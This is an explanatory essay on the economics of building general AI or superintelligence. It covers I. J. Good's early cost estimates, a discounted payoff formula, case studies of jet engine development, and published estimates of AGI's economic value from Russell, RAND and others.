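# Economic incentives to build superintelligence first, and the market value of general problem solving

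## Why would profit lead anyone to build superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do nearly all of that work at about human level or above. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher on AI forecasting, notes that "AI" used to mean a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's, and he suggests "AGI" as the less ambiguous modern term. Either machine would be a general problem solver, meaning its owner could set it to work on problems in almost any field.

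Human intellect produces inventions, which can earn money for their owners. A superintelligence, a machine with more intellect than any person, should produce more and better inventions, so its owner should profit. Unlike the owner of a drug patent, who can sell only that drug, the owner of a general problem solver could use it to look for a drug one month and a battery the next, and to work on designing its own successor.

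That argument shows that the machine would be valuable, but not yet that anyone would make money by building it. Economists distinguish an invention's total value, which is everything it is worth to everyone, from the share kept, which is the fraction that reaches the builder as profit. A vaccine, for example, can save millions of lives and earn its developer a modest sum. An investor also values a payment that arrives in twenty years much less than the same payment today. The payment's value after discounting for the wait is called its present value.

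### Good's early case

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was among the first to put the argument in writing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. People would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and would no longer need to work. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that Good suggested a cost of $100 million for the first such machine. Good guessed that it would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or roughly 13 to 30 years.

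Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good sketched how the cost of a machine might rise with its intelligence. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much. After that, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the level of the baby Newton and better. The builders could educate this machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If Good was right, almost all the money would go on reaching the ordinary human level, and a builder who could afford AGI would have little reason to stop there.

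He gave no measurements to support that last step. In a note, he raised the objection that a brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. He found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable, including that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser transcribes his cost estimate as 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from about $50 million to $5 billion. Good wrote that "it would be cheap at the price." He based the estimate on the size of the human cerebral cortex, which has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He added that the estimate might be too high, since electronic components would work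 about a million times as fast as neurons.

The buyer would get progress on the hardest problems in science, with medicine making giant strides every month. Good also listed drawbacks that would reduce the machine's total value, such as overpopulation once it had eliminated disease and unemployment once it had designed efficient robots. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought there would still be machines "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and that these would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods. An investor could therefore fail to get superintelligence and still own something that people would pay for.

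The essay's editor was less hopeful in a closing note, suggesting that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good machine for a very long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the useful clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, has not held up, but the general worry is serious for anyone estimating the value of pure intellect.

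Good does not ask in the essay who would collect the profit. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. So "cheap at the price" means a bargain for humanity, which could still be a bad investment for a company.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He used "ultraintelligent" for what writers now call superintelligent, meaning able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky later described it as "cognitive reinvestment", in which the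 machine's intellectual output goes into making a more capable machine, much as a growing firm reinvests its earnings.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, includes it when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*. The condition also matters to investors, because an owner who cannot direct the machine has nothing to sell. In 1959 Good had already written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

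Bertram Bowden, who sold some of the first British computers, saw no point in building a machine that merely equals a human mind, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". *Scientists in silico?* (2017) ranks this as perhaps the best argument against anyone ever producing an ultraintelligent machine. The argument has some economic force, because a machine that matches a person earns nothing if the person will do the same work for less. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, reasoned along similar lines in 1960. Muehlhauser points out that when Simon predicted machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, he added that people would keep the jobs in which their comparative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

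But Bowden was pricing only one brain. A person takes some twenty years to raise and educate, works in one place at a time, and keeps the wages. The owner of a trained program can run as many copies as there are computers for, and collects the income from every copy. Raising people also does not produce superintelligence at any price, so the joke is at most an argument against stopping at human level.

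### The payoff formula

An investor deciding whether to pay for such a machine has to combine its value with the odds of getting there first, the wait and the cost. A simple formula does this:

**expected payoff = p × s × V ÷ (1 + r)^t − C**

- V is the total value on arrival, meaning everything the machine will be worth to everyone from that day on, expressed as a single sum.
- s is the share kept.
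- p is the chance that this particular builder is first. It has to allow for the possibility that nobody succeeds.
- t is the number of years until the machine arrives.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the investor could expect from other projects of similar risk.
- C is the cost, also in present value.

Suppose the machine's value, V, is $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below one year's output of the world economy, and the builder faces a 20% chance of being first, a ten-year wait and a discount rate of 10%. Multiplying V by the chance of being first gives $20 trillion. Ten years of discounting divides that by 1.1^10, or about 2.59, which leaves $7.7 trillion. If rivals quickly copy the machine and the builder keeps only 2% of its value, the payoff before costs is about $154 billion. If the builder somehow keeps half, it is about $3.9 trillion. The machine and its benefits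 to the world are the same in both cases, but a builder who expects to keep half can justify spending twenty-five times as much as one who expects to keep 2%.

The wait has a comparable effect, as these figures show for the same V, p and r:

| Years until arrival | Payoff before costs, 2% share | Payoff before costs, 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $248 billion | $6.2 trillion |
| 10 | $154 billion | $3.9 trillion |
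| 20 | $59 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 50 | $3.4 billion | $85 billion |

Suppose that a company in 1962 had believed Good's numbers, spent the whole $500 million at once and wanted a 10% annual return. By 1978, sixteen years later, the money would have had to grow by a factor of about 4.6, to an expected profit of $2.3 billion. If the company had a one-in-five chance of being first and would capture 2% of the machine's value, that value would have had to be about $575 billion, close to the entire output of the United States in 1962. With a 50% share, $23 billion would have been enough. At the top of Good's cost range, both figures are ten times as large. The machine might well have been worth that much, but it would have to be worth far more to be "cheap at the price" for a private builder than for the United Nations.

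The formula is crude in several ways. It leaves out the builder who comes second, who may do nearly as well as the first or may get nothing. It has a single arrival date, but a developer will probably sell weaker machines along the way, as Good half expected. More spending can also raise p and shorten t, so the practical decision is usually whether to spend the next dollar. In the ten-year example, one extra percentage point of probability is worth $7.7 billion to a builder with a 2% share and $193 billion to a builder with a 50% share. Bringing the date forward by a year, with the odds unchanged, is worth about $15 billion at a 2% share and $386 billion at a 50% share.

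A builder could reasonably pay those sums to get ahead of a rival, and the rival can do the same calculation. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* predicts that the governments and corporations able to design AI systems will compete in this way, with their engineers designing ever smarter machines to outperform opponents and maximise their own gain. Five builders with equal chances of winning and a 2% share could each justify spending up to $154 billion, or $771 billion in total, even though four of them will lose.

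### Acting on beliefs

Nobody can observe V, s, p or t before the machine exists, so investors act on estimates. Economists disagree about how much a machine that did all mental work would be worth, and about how much of that value competitors and governments would leave to the builder. An investor who applies the formula correctly but expects to keep half of the value and keeps only 2% will spend far too much.

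Beliefs about how long the wait will be have changed a great deal. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had postponed his date for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from sixteen years in 1962 to twenty-four in 1970, which at a discount rate of 10% cuts the present value of the prize by slightly more than half. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found that 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. For anyone in the last group, discounting at 10% leaves less than a hundredth of the payoff. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". With a 2% share and the example's other figures, the payoff would be worth $248 billion at his lower bound and less than a billionth of a dollar at his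 upper bound.

Funding was roughly consistent with these beliefs, though the evidence is loose, since most of the early funders were governments that weren't seeking profit. Muehlhauser cites histories saying that the United States cancelled its support for machine translation after a discouraging report in 1966, and that Britain stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities after another in 1973. Other historians remember 1975 to 1985 as boom years. These accounts can both be right, because by then much of the money was going to expert systems, programs that did one narrow job using rules taken from specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, R1, to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. R1's total value was tiny compared with that of Good's machine, but R1 already worked, and the company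 that used it kept the savings.

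## What would a single invention, such as a better aircraft engine, earn?

R1 saved money by doing one job inside the company that used it. The owner of a general problem solver could also have it design products to sell. A more efficient jet engine is a good example because airlines report their fuel spending and engine makers have left fairly complete records of what new engines cost them.

Most airliners use turbofans. A turbofan burns fuel in a small, hot core, and the core's turbines drive a large fan that pushes most of the air around the core. Moving a lot of air slowly wastes less energy than moving a little air quickly, so engineers have been making fans larger for sixty years. A problem solver designing a better engine would have to solve the mechanical problems that each increase in size brings.

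### From design to cash

Suppose the machine has produced complete drawings for an engine that burns 15% less fuel. The machine's owner still has to test the design, get regulatory approval, get the engine onto an aircraft and manufacture thousands of them. The RISE programme gives an idea of how long this takes experienced people. CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, unveiled RISE in 2021 to develop an "open fan" engine, whose fan has no casing and can therefore be larger. The engine is meant to burn over 20% less fuel than those in service today. By July 2026 CFM had run about 500 test campaigns and had more than 2,000 engineers working on the programme, according to GE Aerospace's *Open Fan Advances Toward Flight Test Demonstration* (2026).

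Better thinking should shorten design more than any other step. CFM took five years to complete the preliminary design reviews of its fan and core, and could then start making parts for a ground demonstrator (AirInsight, 2026). A machine might do the calculations in days, but some of those five years went on experiments the designers needed before they could settle the shapes. Good ideas are also most valuable early on. According to a NASA (2013) article on an earlier engine, a programme in full development can spend $2 million a day, while spending a few thousand dollars a day five years earlier makes the later work go much more smoothly.

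New materials take longer to develop. A machine could propose a better alloy, but somebody has to cast it and find out how it cracks after thousands of hours at high temperature. Engineers then have to test individual parts. CFM has been testing fan blades against impacts, ice, vibration and fatigue. It ran a new low-pressure turbine, the part that drives the fan, for more than 1,000 hours, and put new turbine blades through more than 2,000 cycles of dust. Better thinking can reduce the number of parts that fail and have to be retested, but it can't speed up a test that has to run for 1,000 hours.

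Engineers then test the whole engine, first on the ground and then in the air. When CFM launched RISE, it planned the test flights for the middle of the decade, FlightGlobal reported at the time. The flights are now planned for the end of the decade, according to GE Aerospace's *Airbus and CFM International unveil the new A380 Flight Lab livery* (2026). A regulator must then certify the production engine, and it wants evidence from real hardware, including evidence of what happens when the engine takes in a bird or loses a fan blade at full speed.

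Even a certified engine earns nothing until an aircraft maker chooses it. AirInsight reports that Airbus is due to decide on its next single-aisle airliner in 2030 and has not committed to an open fan engine. According to ICAO's *Taking Flight Towards Greater Sustainability with CFM International’s RISE Initiative* (2025), an engine based on RISE could be available in the second half of the 2030s.

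After that, factories have to build aircraft fast enough to meet demand. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted a backlog of 18,100 aircraft in May 2026. It says the shortage of new aircraft halted the industry's gains in fuel efficiency in 2024 and 2025, for the first time in history. More efficient engines were already on sale, but airlines could not get enough aircraft that had them.

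The last step is maintenance. Engine makers often earn little on the engine and make their profit on parts and repairs over the following decades. Airlines know this and consider the total cost. Arjan Hegeman, who runs GE Aerospace's work on future engines, told reporters that RISE has to deliver a low cost of ownership, of which fuel is only a part, according to the trade publication AIN (2026). An engine that saves 15% on fuel but spends twice as long in the repair shop might be worth nothing to an airline.

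### What real engines have cost

Rolls-Royce offered its RB211 engine to the American aircraft maker Lockheed in 1967, hoping to cut fuel consumption by 25% and promising that the engine would be ready for service in 1971. Aeroplane (2026) suggests calling that promise "a triumph of ambition over reality". The government had agreed to cover about 70% of the launching cost, then estimated at £65 million. By November 1970 the estimate had reached £135 million, the minister responsible told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1970).

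One cause was the fan blades, which Rolls-Royce had made from a new carbon-fibre composite much lighter than titanium. The blades passed their other tests, but in May 1970 they shattered when engineers fired a chicken carcass into the fan at high speed. A good enough simulation might have predicted this if anyone had measured how the composite behaved under that kind of blow. Better engineering would not have fixed the contract, in which Rolls-Royce had agreed a price of about £230,000 an engine. By September 1970 it expected each engine to cost more than that to make.

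Hansard records that the board decided it could not lawfully go on trading even if the government paid another £42 million of aid in full. The company collapsed on 4 February 1971 and the government nationalised it. Launching the engine had cost about £100 million by then, and finishing it would cost another £125 million, according to Hansard (1972). The total of £225 million was about three and a half times the first estimate. Another parliamentary answer in Hansard put the net loss on building engines for committed customers at up to £70 million. Hansard (1974) reports that the government's estimated cost since the collapse, covering development and the sale of 555 engines, had fallen from £170 million to £142 million.

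The RB211 entered service in April 1972, about a year late, and became a reliable engine. Qantas later found that Boeing 747s with an improved version burned roughly 7% less fuel than its own 747s, a saving of about $1 million a year per aircraft at 1980 prices. Rolls-Royce's current Trent engines descend from the RB211. The design was worth a lot in total, but the people who first paid for it lost their company before the engine entered service.

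Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan has a gear between the fan and the turbine that drives it, which lets both run at a good speed. In an ordinary turbofan the two share a shaft, so the fan turns too fast and the turbine too slowly. When the company took up the idea in the late 1980s, the only reliable gearboxes for engines of that power were the size of houses, according to an editorial in FlightGlobal. Pratt & Whitney spent 20 years and about $10 billion getting a small enough one into an airliner's engine. *State-of-the-art gear system* (Chandrakanth, 2016) gives the fuel saving as 16% against the best engines of the day.

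The first production engines had a series of faults, none of which FlightGlobal attributes directly to the gear. A worse problem came to light in 2023. Metal powder from one of Pratt & Whitney's own plants had contained microscopic iron particles, which could cause engine components to crack. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that the parent company, RTX, took a $3 billion charge and expected to remove 600 to 700 engines from aircraft for inspection. AirInsight put the gross cost at $6 billion to $7 billion. It also reported that the geared turbofan's problems still cost RTX nearly $1 billion in cash in 2025, with repairs continuing through 2026.

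The benefits arrived slowly by comparison. 50skyshades' *Pratt & Whitney GTF Engines Achieve Milestone Fuel and Emissions Savings* carries a company announcement that the engines had saved a billion gallons of fuel since entering service. At $90 a barrel, IATA's average jet fuel price for 2025, that fuel was worth about $2.1 billion, or about a fifth of what Pratt & Whitney had invested. The engines will go on saving fuel for decades, but an investor discounting at 10% would give the later decades little weight.

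RISE would cost about as much. In December 2024, Safran's chief executive estimated that taking it from demonstrator to production would cost around €10 billion ($10.5 billion), split between GE and Safran, FlightGlobal reported. He based the estimate on the company's experience with its previous engine, the Leap.

### A worked example

Suppose that airlines spend $250 billion a year on fuel, close to IATA's figure of $252 billion for 2025. A 15% saving on all of it is worth $37.5 billion a year. If the seller captures half of that through the price of the engines and their maintenance, it receives $18.75 billion a year. The airlines keep the other half, which gives them a reason to buy.

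Suppose also that the engine enters service after eight years and that adoption then rises evenly over the next twenty. The seller receives a twentieth of the $18.75 billion in the first year of sales, two twentieths in the second, and the full amount in the twentieth year. These receipts total $197 billion. Discounted at 10%, they have a present value of about $28 billion, before subtracting the cost of developing and building the engines.

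Most of the reduction comes from the wait and the slow adoption. Cutting the wait to four years raises the present value to about $41 billion. A twenty-year wait, roughly what Pratt & Whitney had, lowers it to about $9 billion.

Fuel has become much more expensive since 2025 because of the war in Iran. In June 2026 IATA expected a fuel bill of $350 billion for the year. Its December forecast for 2027 is a record $438 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Airfares forecast to rise in 2027 amid record jet fuel costs* (2026). The same engine is then worth considerably more:

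| Yearly fuel bill | Saving at full adoption | Present value of seller's half, 8-year wait | Present value of seller's half, 4-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion (the example) | $37.5 billion | $28 billion | $41 billion |
| $350 billion (June forecast for 2026) | $52.5 billion | $39 billion | $57 billion |
| $438 billion (December forecast for 2027) | $65.7 billion | $49 billion | $72 billion |

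The bottom row is probably too generous, because it assumes that a wartime fuel price lasts for almost three decades. An engine designer in 2026 has to guess the price of fuel from the mid-2030s to the 2050s, and skill with engines doesn't help with that. Expensive fuel would also make airlines want the engine more but leave them less able to afford it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Airline profits set to fall as fuel costs climb* reports that IATA expects airlines to earn 3.3% on their capital in 2027, against a cost of capital of 8.9%.

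Two of the example's other assumptions are also generous. Aircraft come in several sizes, so a seller who wanted the saving on the entire fuel bill would have to develop several engines. A single programme costing $10.5 billion, spread evenly over the eight years, has a present value of about $7 billion. Half of the saving is also a large share for the seller to keep when a rival can achieve the same result another way. CFM's Leap burned 15% less fuel than its predecessor without a gear, almost the same improvement that Pratt & Whitney advertised with one. An airline that can choose between two such engines will not give half of the saving to either maker.

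### Why the inventor may not be the one who profits

So far the seller has been an engine maker. An AI company that owns only the drawings lacks nearly everything else on the list: test cells, a factory, engineers whom regulators trust, repair shops near the airlines' hubs, and enough capital to survive a $6 billion mistake. In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece used the term "complementary assets" for whatever an innovator needs besides the innovation to make money from it. He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate and the complementary assets are scarce, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the assets.

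Teece's best-known case is the CT scanner. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in the early 1970s, but EMI had little experience selling and servicing complicated equipment in American hospitals, while General Electric had plenty. EMI left the business within about eight years.

Airliner engines are an extreme case, since only a handful of companies in the world can bring a large one into service. Those companies also depend less on any one design than an AI company that has only that design, however brilliant it is. Safran's chief executive told investors that the technology in each RISE module would suit other engine layouts, so the company was ready for "any kind of outcome".

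Suppose the AI company licenses its design for 5% of the engine maker's receipts. In the $28 billion example, it would get $1.4 billion in present value, or 2.5% of the value of the fuel saved over those years. That is a good return on a few weeks of computing, but it wouldn't pay for a superintelligence. The company could improve its terms by getting engine makers to compete for the design, by patenting whatever is hardest to work around, or by buying an engine maker. It could also stop selling designs and charge engine makers to use the machine.

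### Products that pay sooner

An engine is close to the slow end of the range. These are rough orders of magnitude for some other things that a general problem solver might produce:

| Product | Main test | Cost of testing | Time to first income | Value today of $1 of that income, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner engine | Rigs, test flights, certification | Billions of dollars | 8 to 20 years | 47 to 15 cents |
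| New drug | Trials in people | Hundreds of millions to a few billion, counting failures | 10 to 15 years | 39 to 24 cents |
| Trading strategy | Past prices, then small real trades | Thousands to a few million | Weeks to months | Over 90 cents |
| Software | Running it | Often little more than computer time | Days to months | Over 90 cents |

As with an engine, finding the initial design for a drug, the candidate molecule, is a small part of the work, and the trials have to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. A trading strategy needs no factory or customers, but a search through enough old prices will always find rules that worked by luck, so the real test is to trade. A good rule also earns a lower percentage return as its owner trades more money, because the owner's orders move the price, and other traders may find the same rule. Software goes from invention to use fastest,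 since the machine that writes a program can usually run it too.

An owner who needs money soon would therefore start with software and trading rather than engines, even if the engine had the larger total value. If the receipts in the engine example began immediately, they would be worth $60 billion instead of $28 billion.

### Ideas waiting for a test

Some evidence suggests that testing already holds back people who use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved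 over the previous two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

Checking the AI's output also uses up part of the time saved. Codreanu, an economist at Google, told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. The burden varies by field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields could complete the whole research cycle on a computer. Nearly a quarter of all the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

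These figures are uncertain because the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users of AI, and because people are not very good at estimating how much time they save. The study also did not measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good, and a long queue of poor ones would not be much of a loss. Still, other institutions describe the same problem. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* argues that laboratory experiments and clinical trials cannot easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of such ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders, even though Google sells the AI and might be expected to play the problem down.

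### Could the machine speed up the testing too?

One reply is that a machine able to design engines could also design better simulations, test rigs and factories. A backlog in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what would limit a superintelligence, which could work on the backlog itself. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more modestly that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. Running fewer, better tests would save much of the time that running faster ones would.

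The engine record partly supports the reply. CFM's 1,000 hours of turbine running would take six weeks if the rig never stopped, but the programme will last at least fourteen years. Much of the rest goes on making parts, preparing rigs, interpreting results and starting again after a failure, and a very capable machine could help with all of that. It might also have caught the iron particles in Pratt & Whitney's metal powder, a fault that better drawings would not have removed. Such a machine could plausibly halve an eight-year wait, though nobody has yet shown this for an engine.

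In the worked example, with a $250 billion fuel bill, removing the whole $10.5 billion development cost of one engine would save about $7 billion in present value. Cutting the wait from eight years to four would add $13 billion. Speeding up the factories, so that adoption takes ten years instead of twenty and then stays complete for the rest of the period, would add $18 billion. The shorter wait and faster adoption together would raise the seller's receipts from $28 billion to about $68 billion.

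The largest single gain is thus in manufacturing, where the machine's owner has the least control. Faster adoption would require aircraft makers to expand plants that already can't meet their orders, and airlines to retire aircraft that still fly well. A machine could plan the expansion, but people or robots would have to carry it out. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory robots are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive.

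Regulators and customers would also need reasons to trust the machine. A regulator might accept a simulation in place of a test once the simulation had correctly predicted the results of many real tests, but building that record would take years of testing. The first engine designed by a general problem solver would therefore probably go through most of the usual test programme, though the tenth might need much less testing.

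## How much would a machine that can do all mental work be worth?

A machine that could do all mental work would have customers in every industry, so an estimate of its total value has to start from the size of the whole economy. One method is to add up the wages of the people whose work the machine could do. Another is to guess how much richer the world would become and take the present value of the extra output. Economists also add machine workers to standard growth models and calculate how fast output rises. The estimates range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to an economy that almost doubles every year, partly because they are for different machines.

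### Adding up wages

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers received 55.48% of output in 2025. Total American pay is therefore about $16.6 trillion a year.

Only some of that pays for mental work. Karger and colleagues class about 20% of the labour force as white-collar, and at average pay those workers would earn $3.4 trillion a year. The true figure must be higher, because white-collar workers earn more than average and nurses, teachers and mechanics also do mental work. If half of all pay is for mental work, the total is $8.3 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, receiving that much every year forever is worth $166 trillion today, since $166 trillion invested at 5% would yield the same income.

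This measures what employers now spend, which can differ a lot from what the world would gain. Suppose a company replaces an accountant paid $80,000 a year with a machine that costs $5,000 a year to run. The company saves $75,000 a year. If the accountant finds other work worth $80,000, the world also gains $75,000, because it gets the new work as well as the accounts. If the accountant finds no other work, the company gains $75,000 but the accountant loses $80,000, so the world is $5,000 worse off unless the accountant enjoys the free time.

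The wage bill can also underestimate what the machine is worth. It leaves out legal advice that a family can't afford now but would buy for a dollar. It also leaves out the value of solving problems that no person can solve, which is most of what a superintelligence would add.

### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, estimates the value of general-purpose AI from the extra output it could produce. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he imagines that it gives everyone on Earth a living standard that would be respectable in a developed country, which he sets, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he puts the present value of the increase at $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion).

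A tenfold rise from about $75 trillion a year adds about $675 trillion a year. Dividing that by Russell's discount rate of 5% gives a present value of about $13,500 trillion, or 135 times the $100 trillion in the payoff example.

The calculation assumes that the whole increase arrives at once. If it arrived in full after 30 years, the present value would be smaller by a factor of 1.05^30, or about 4.32, which leaves about $3,100 trillion. Russell makes a gentler adjustment, phasing the technology in over ten years, which gives $9.4 quadrillion, or over twenty, which gives $6.8 quadrillion. The choice of discount rate matters as well:

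| Wait before the full increase | Present value at 5% | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,500 trillion | $6,750 trillion |
| 10 years | $8,300 trillion | $2,600 trillion |
| 20 years | $5,100 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| 30 years | $3,100 trillion | $390 trillion |

There is some reason to use the higher rate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that interest rates would be high if such a world were near, since everybody would want money to build chip factories and power plants.

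Russell thinks that AI could raise output per person tenfold by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, without relying on new inventions. The last tenfold rise, between 1820 and 2010, took railways, electricity, computers and much else. He also assumes robots that can build bridges and cook dinner for a hundred guests, so a machine that could only think would not produce the whole sum.

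He also credits AI with the whole increase, although world output would more than double in thirty years without it if growth were 3% a year. He does not subtract the cost of the houses, mines and factories that the richer world would need. He warns that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. The figure is best read as the value of a very good outcome, before costs.

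Stuart Russell rounded the figure up to $14 quadrillion in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He called current investment in AI a "rounding error" by comparison, and likened the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as it gets closer. Discounting explains only a little of that growing pull, since at a 5% discount rate the prize's present value rises 5% with each year that passes. Any faster increase has to come from better odds of success. Google DeepMind researchers repeat Russell's estimate in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), so their paper is not independent support for it.

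### Machines as extra workers

Russell picks a level of output and works backwards. A growth model starts from the number of workers. The economist Tom Cunningham sets out the argument in a draft essay (Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*), using a formula found in most economics textbooks:

**output = productivity × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)**

Capital means machines and buildings. The exponent on labour is two-thirds because workers have traditionally received about two-thirds of income. If AGI can do everything a worker does, each copy counts as one more unit of labour.

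Suppose the combined number of human and machine workers doubles in a year, while capital and productivity stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. (Cunningham's draft mistakenly gives the rise as a third.) With the 55% share that American workers received in 2025, the factor would be 1.47.

Capital would not stay fixed for long, because a richer economy can invest more. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, and each year it invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. If labour doubles every year, output rises by about 60% in the first year and 75% in the fifth, when the economy reaches 13 times its original size. Growth then approaches 100% a year as capital growth catches up with labour growth. Machine researchers would raise productivity too. Cunningham expects growth to slow eventually when land, energy or minerals run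 short.

He bases the yearly doubling on the number of chips. He expects the world to have the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, and counts each as one worker. He assumes that they are all in the United States and that their number doubles every year. The American labour force is about 170 million, so the combined workforce of people and chips would grow by 37% in the first year and 70% in the third, and would come close to doubling each year only later.

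Counting one chip as one worker is more doubtful. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and an H100 chip performs about 10^15. If a machine worker needed as many operations as a brain, 100 million chips would supply between 100,000 and 10 million workers. A program may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, or it may need more, and the value of AGI in its early years depends heavily on how many it needs.

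The same uncertainty dominates the results of the most detailed simulation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two versions of the American economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace any worker or researcher, and their number depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions. Across them, each agent did the work of one to ten people in production, and the number of agents that a unit of hardware could run varied by a factor of a thousand. The number of agents per unit of hardware had the largest effect on Agent World's final lead over Tool World.

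| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size in 2045, compared with Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few simulations with explosive growth raise the 3.55 figure. After twenty years, an economy growing at the median rate of 4.6% would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and had too little hardware.

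Sytsma assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, that engineers have made them safe, and that the change causes no disruption, so he presents the result as an upper bound on the economic gain. To be just as attractive up to 2045, Tool World would need a benefit outside the model, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's US output, or roughly $32 trillion to $75 trillion, depending on how much society dislikes risk. This is far less than Russell's figure, and the gap is too large to explain by the United States being only about a quarter of the world economy. Sytsma's figure is also lower because he discounts at 8%, stops counting in 2045, and has most of his simulated economies growing far less than tenfold.

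He also estimates what society would gain if agents became able to copy themselves one year sooner. The median gain is 60% of a year's output, or about $1.4 trillion for each month sooner. The gain is below 20% in 5% of the simulations and above 380% in another 5%.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, looks at the very long run, and his conclusions depend on fewer guesses. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottleneck work, while fine dining and live performance are probably accessory. He assumes that AGI can do any job, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute grows without limit. AGI then automates all bottleneck work, though some accessory work may be left to people, and output ends up growing at the same rate as compute.

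If AGI also does the science, growth is faster. If compute grows by 30% a year, output grows by 30% × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3, that is 40% a year. This is extraordinary by historical standards, but growth would keep accelerating without end only if the growth of compute did too.

In this model a worker earns no more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo still finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and earn what they earned before. He notes that this argument fails if machines use up something scarce that workers also need, possibly land. The owners of compute receive nearly all the remaining income, so someone who built a brilliant program but had few chips would have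 little to sell.

### Why some estimates are so low

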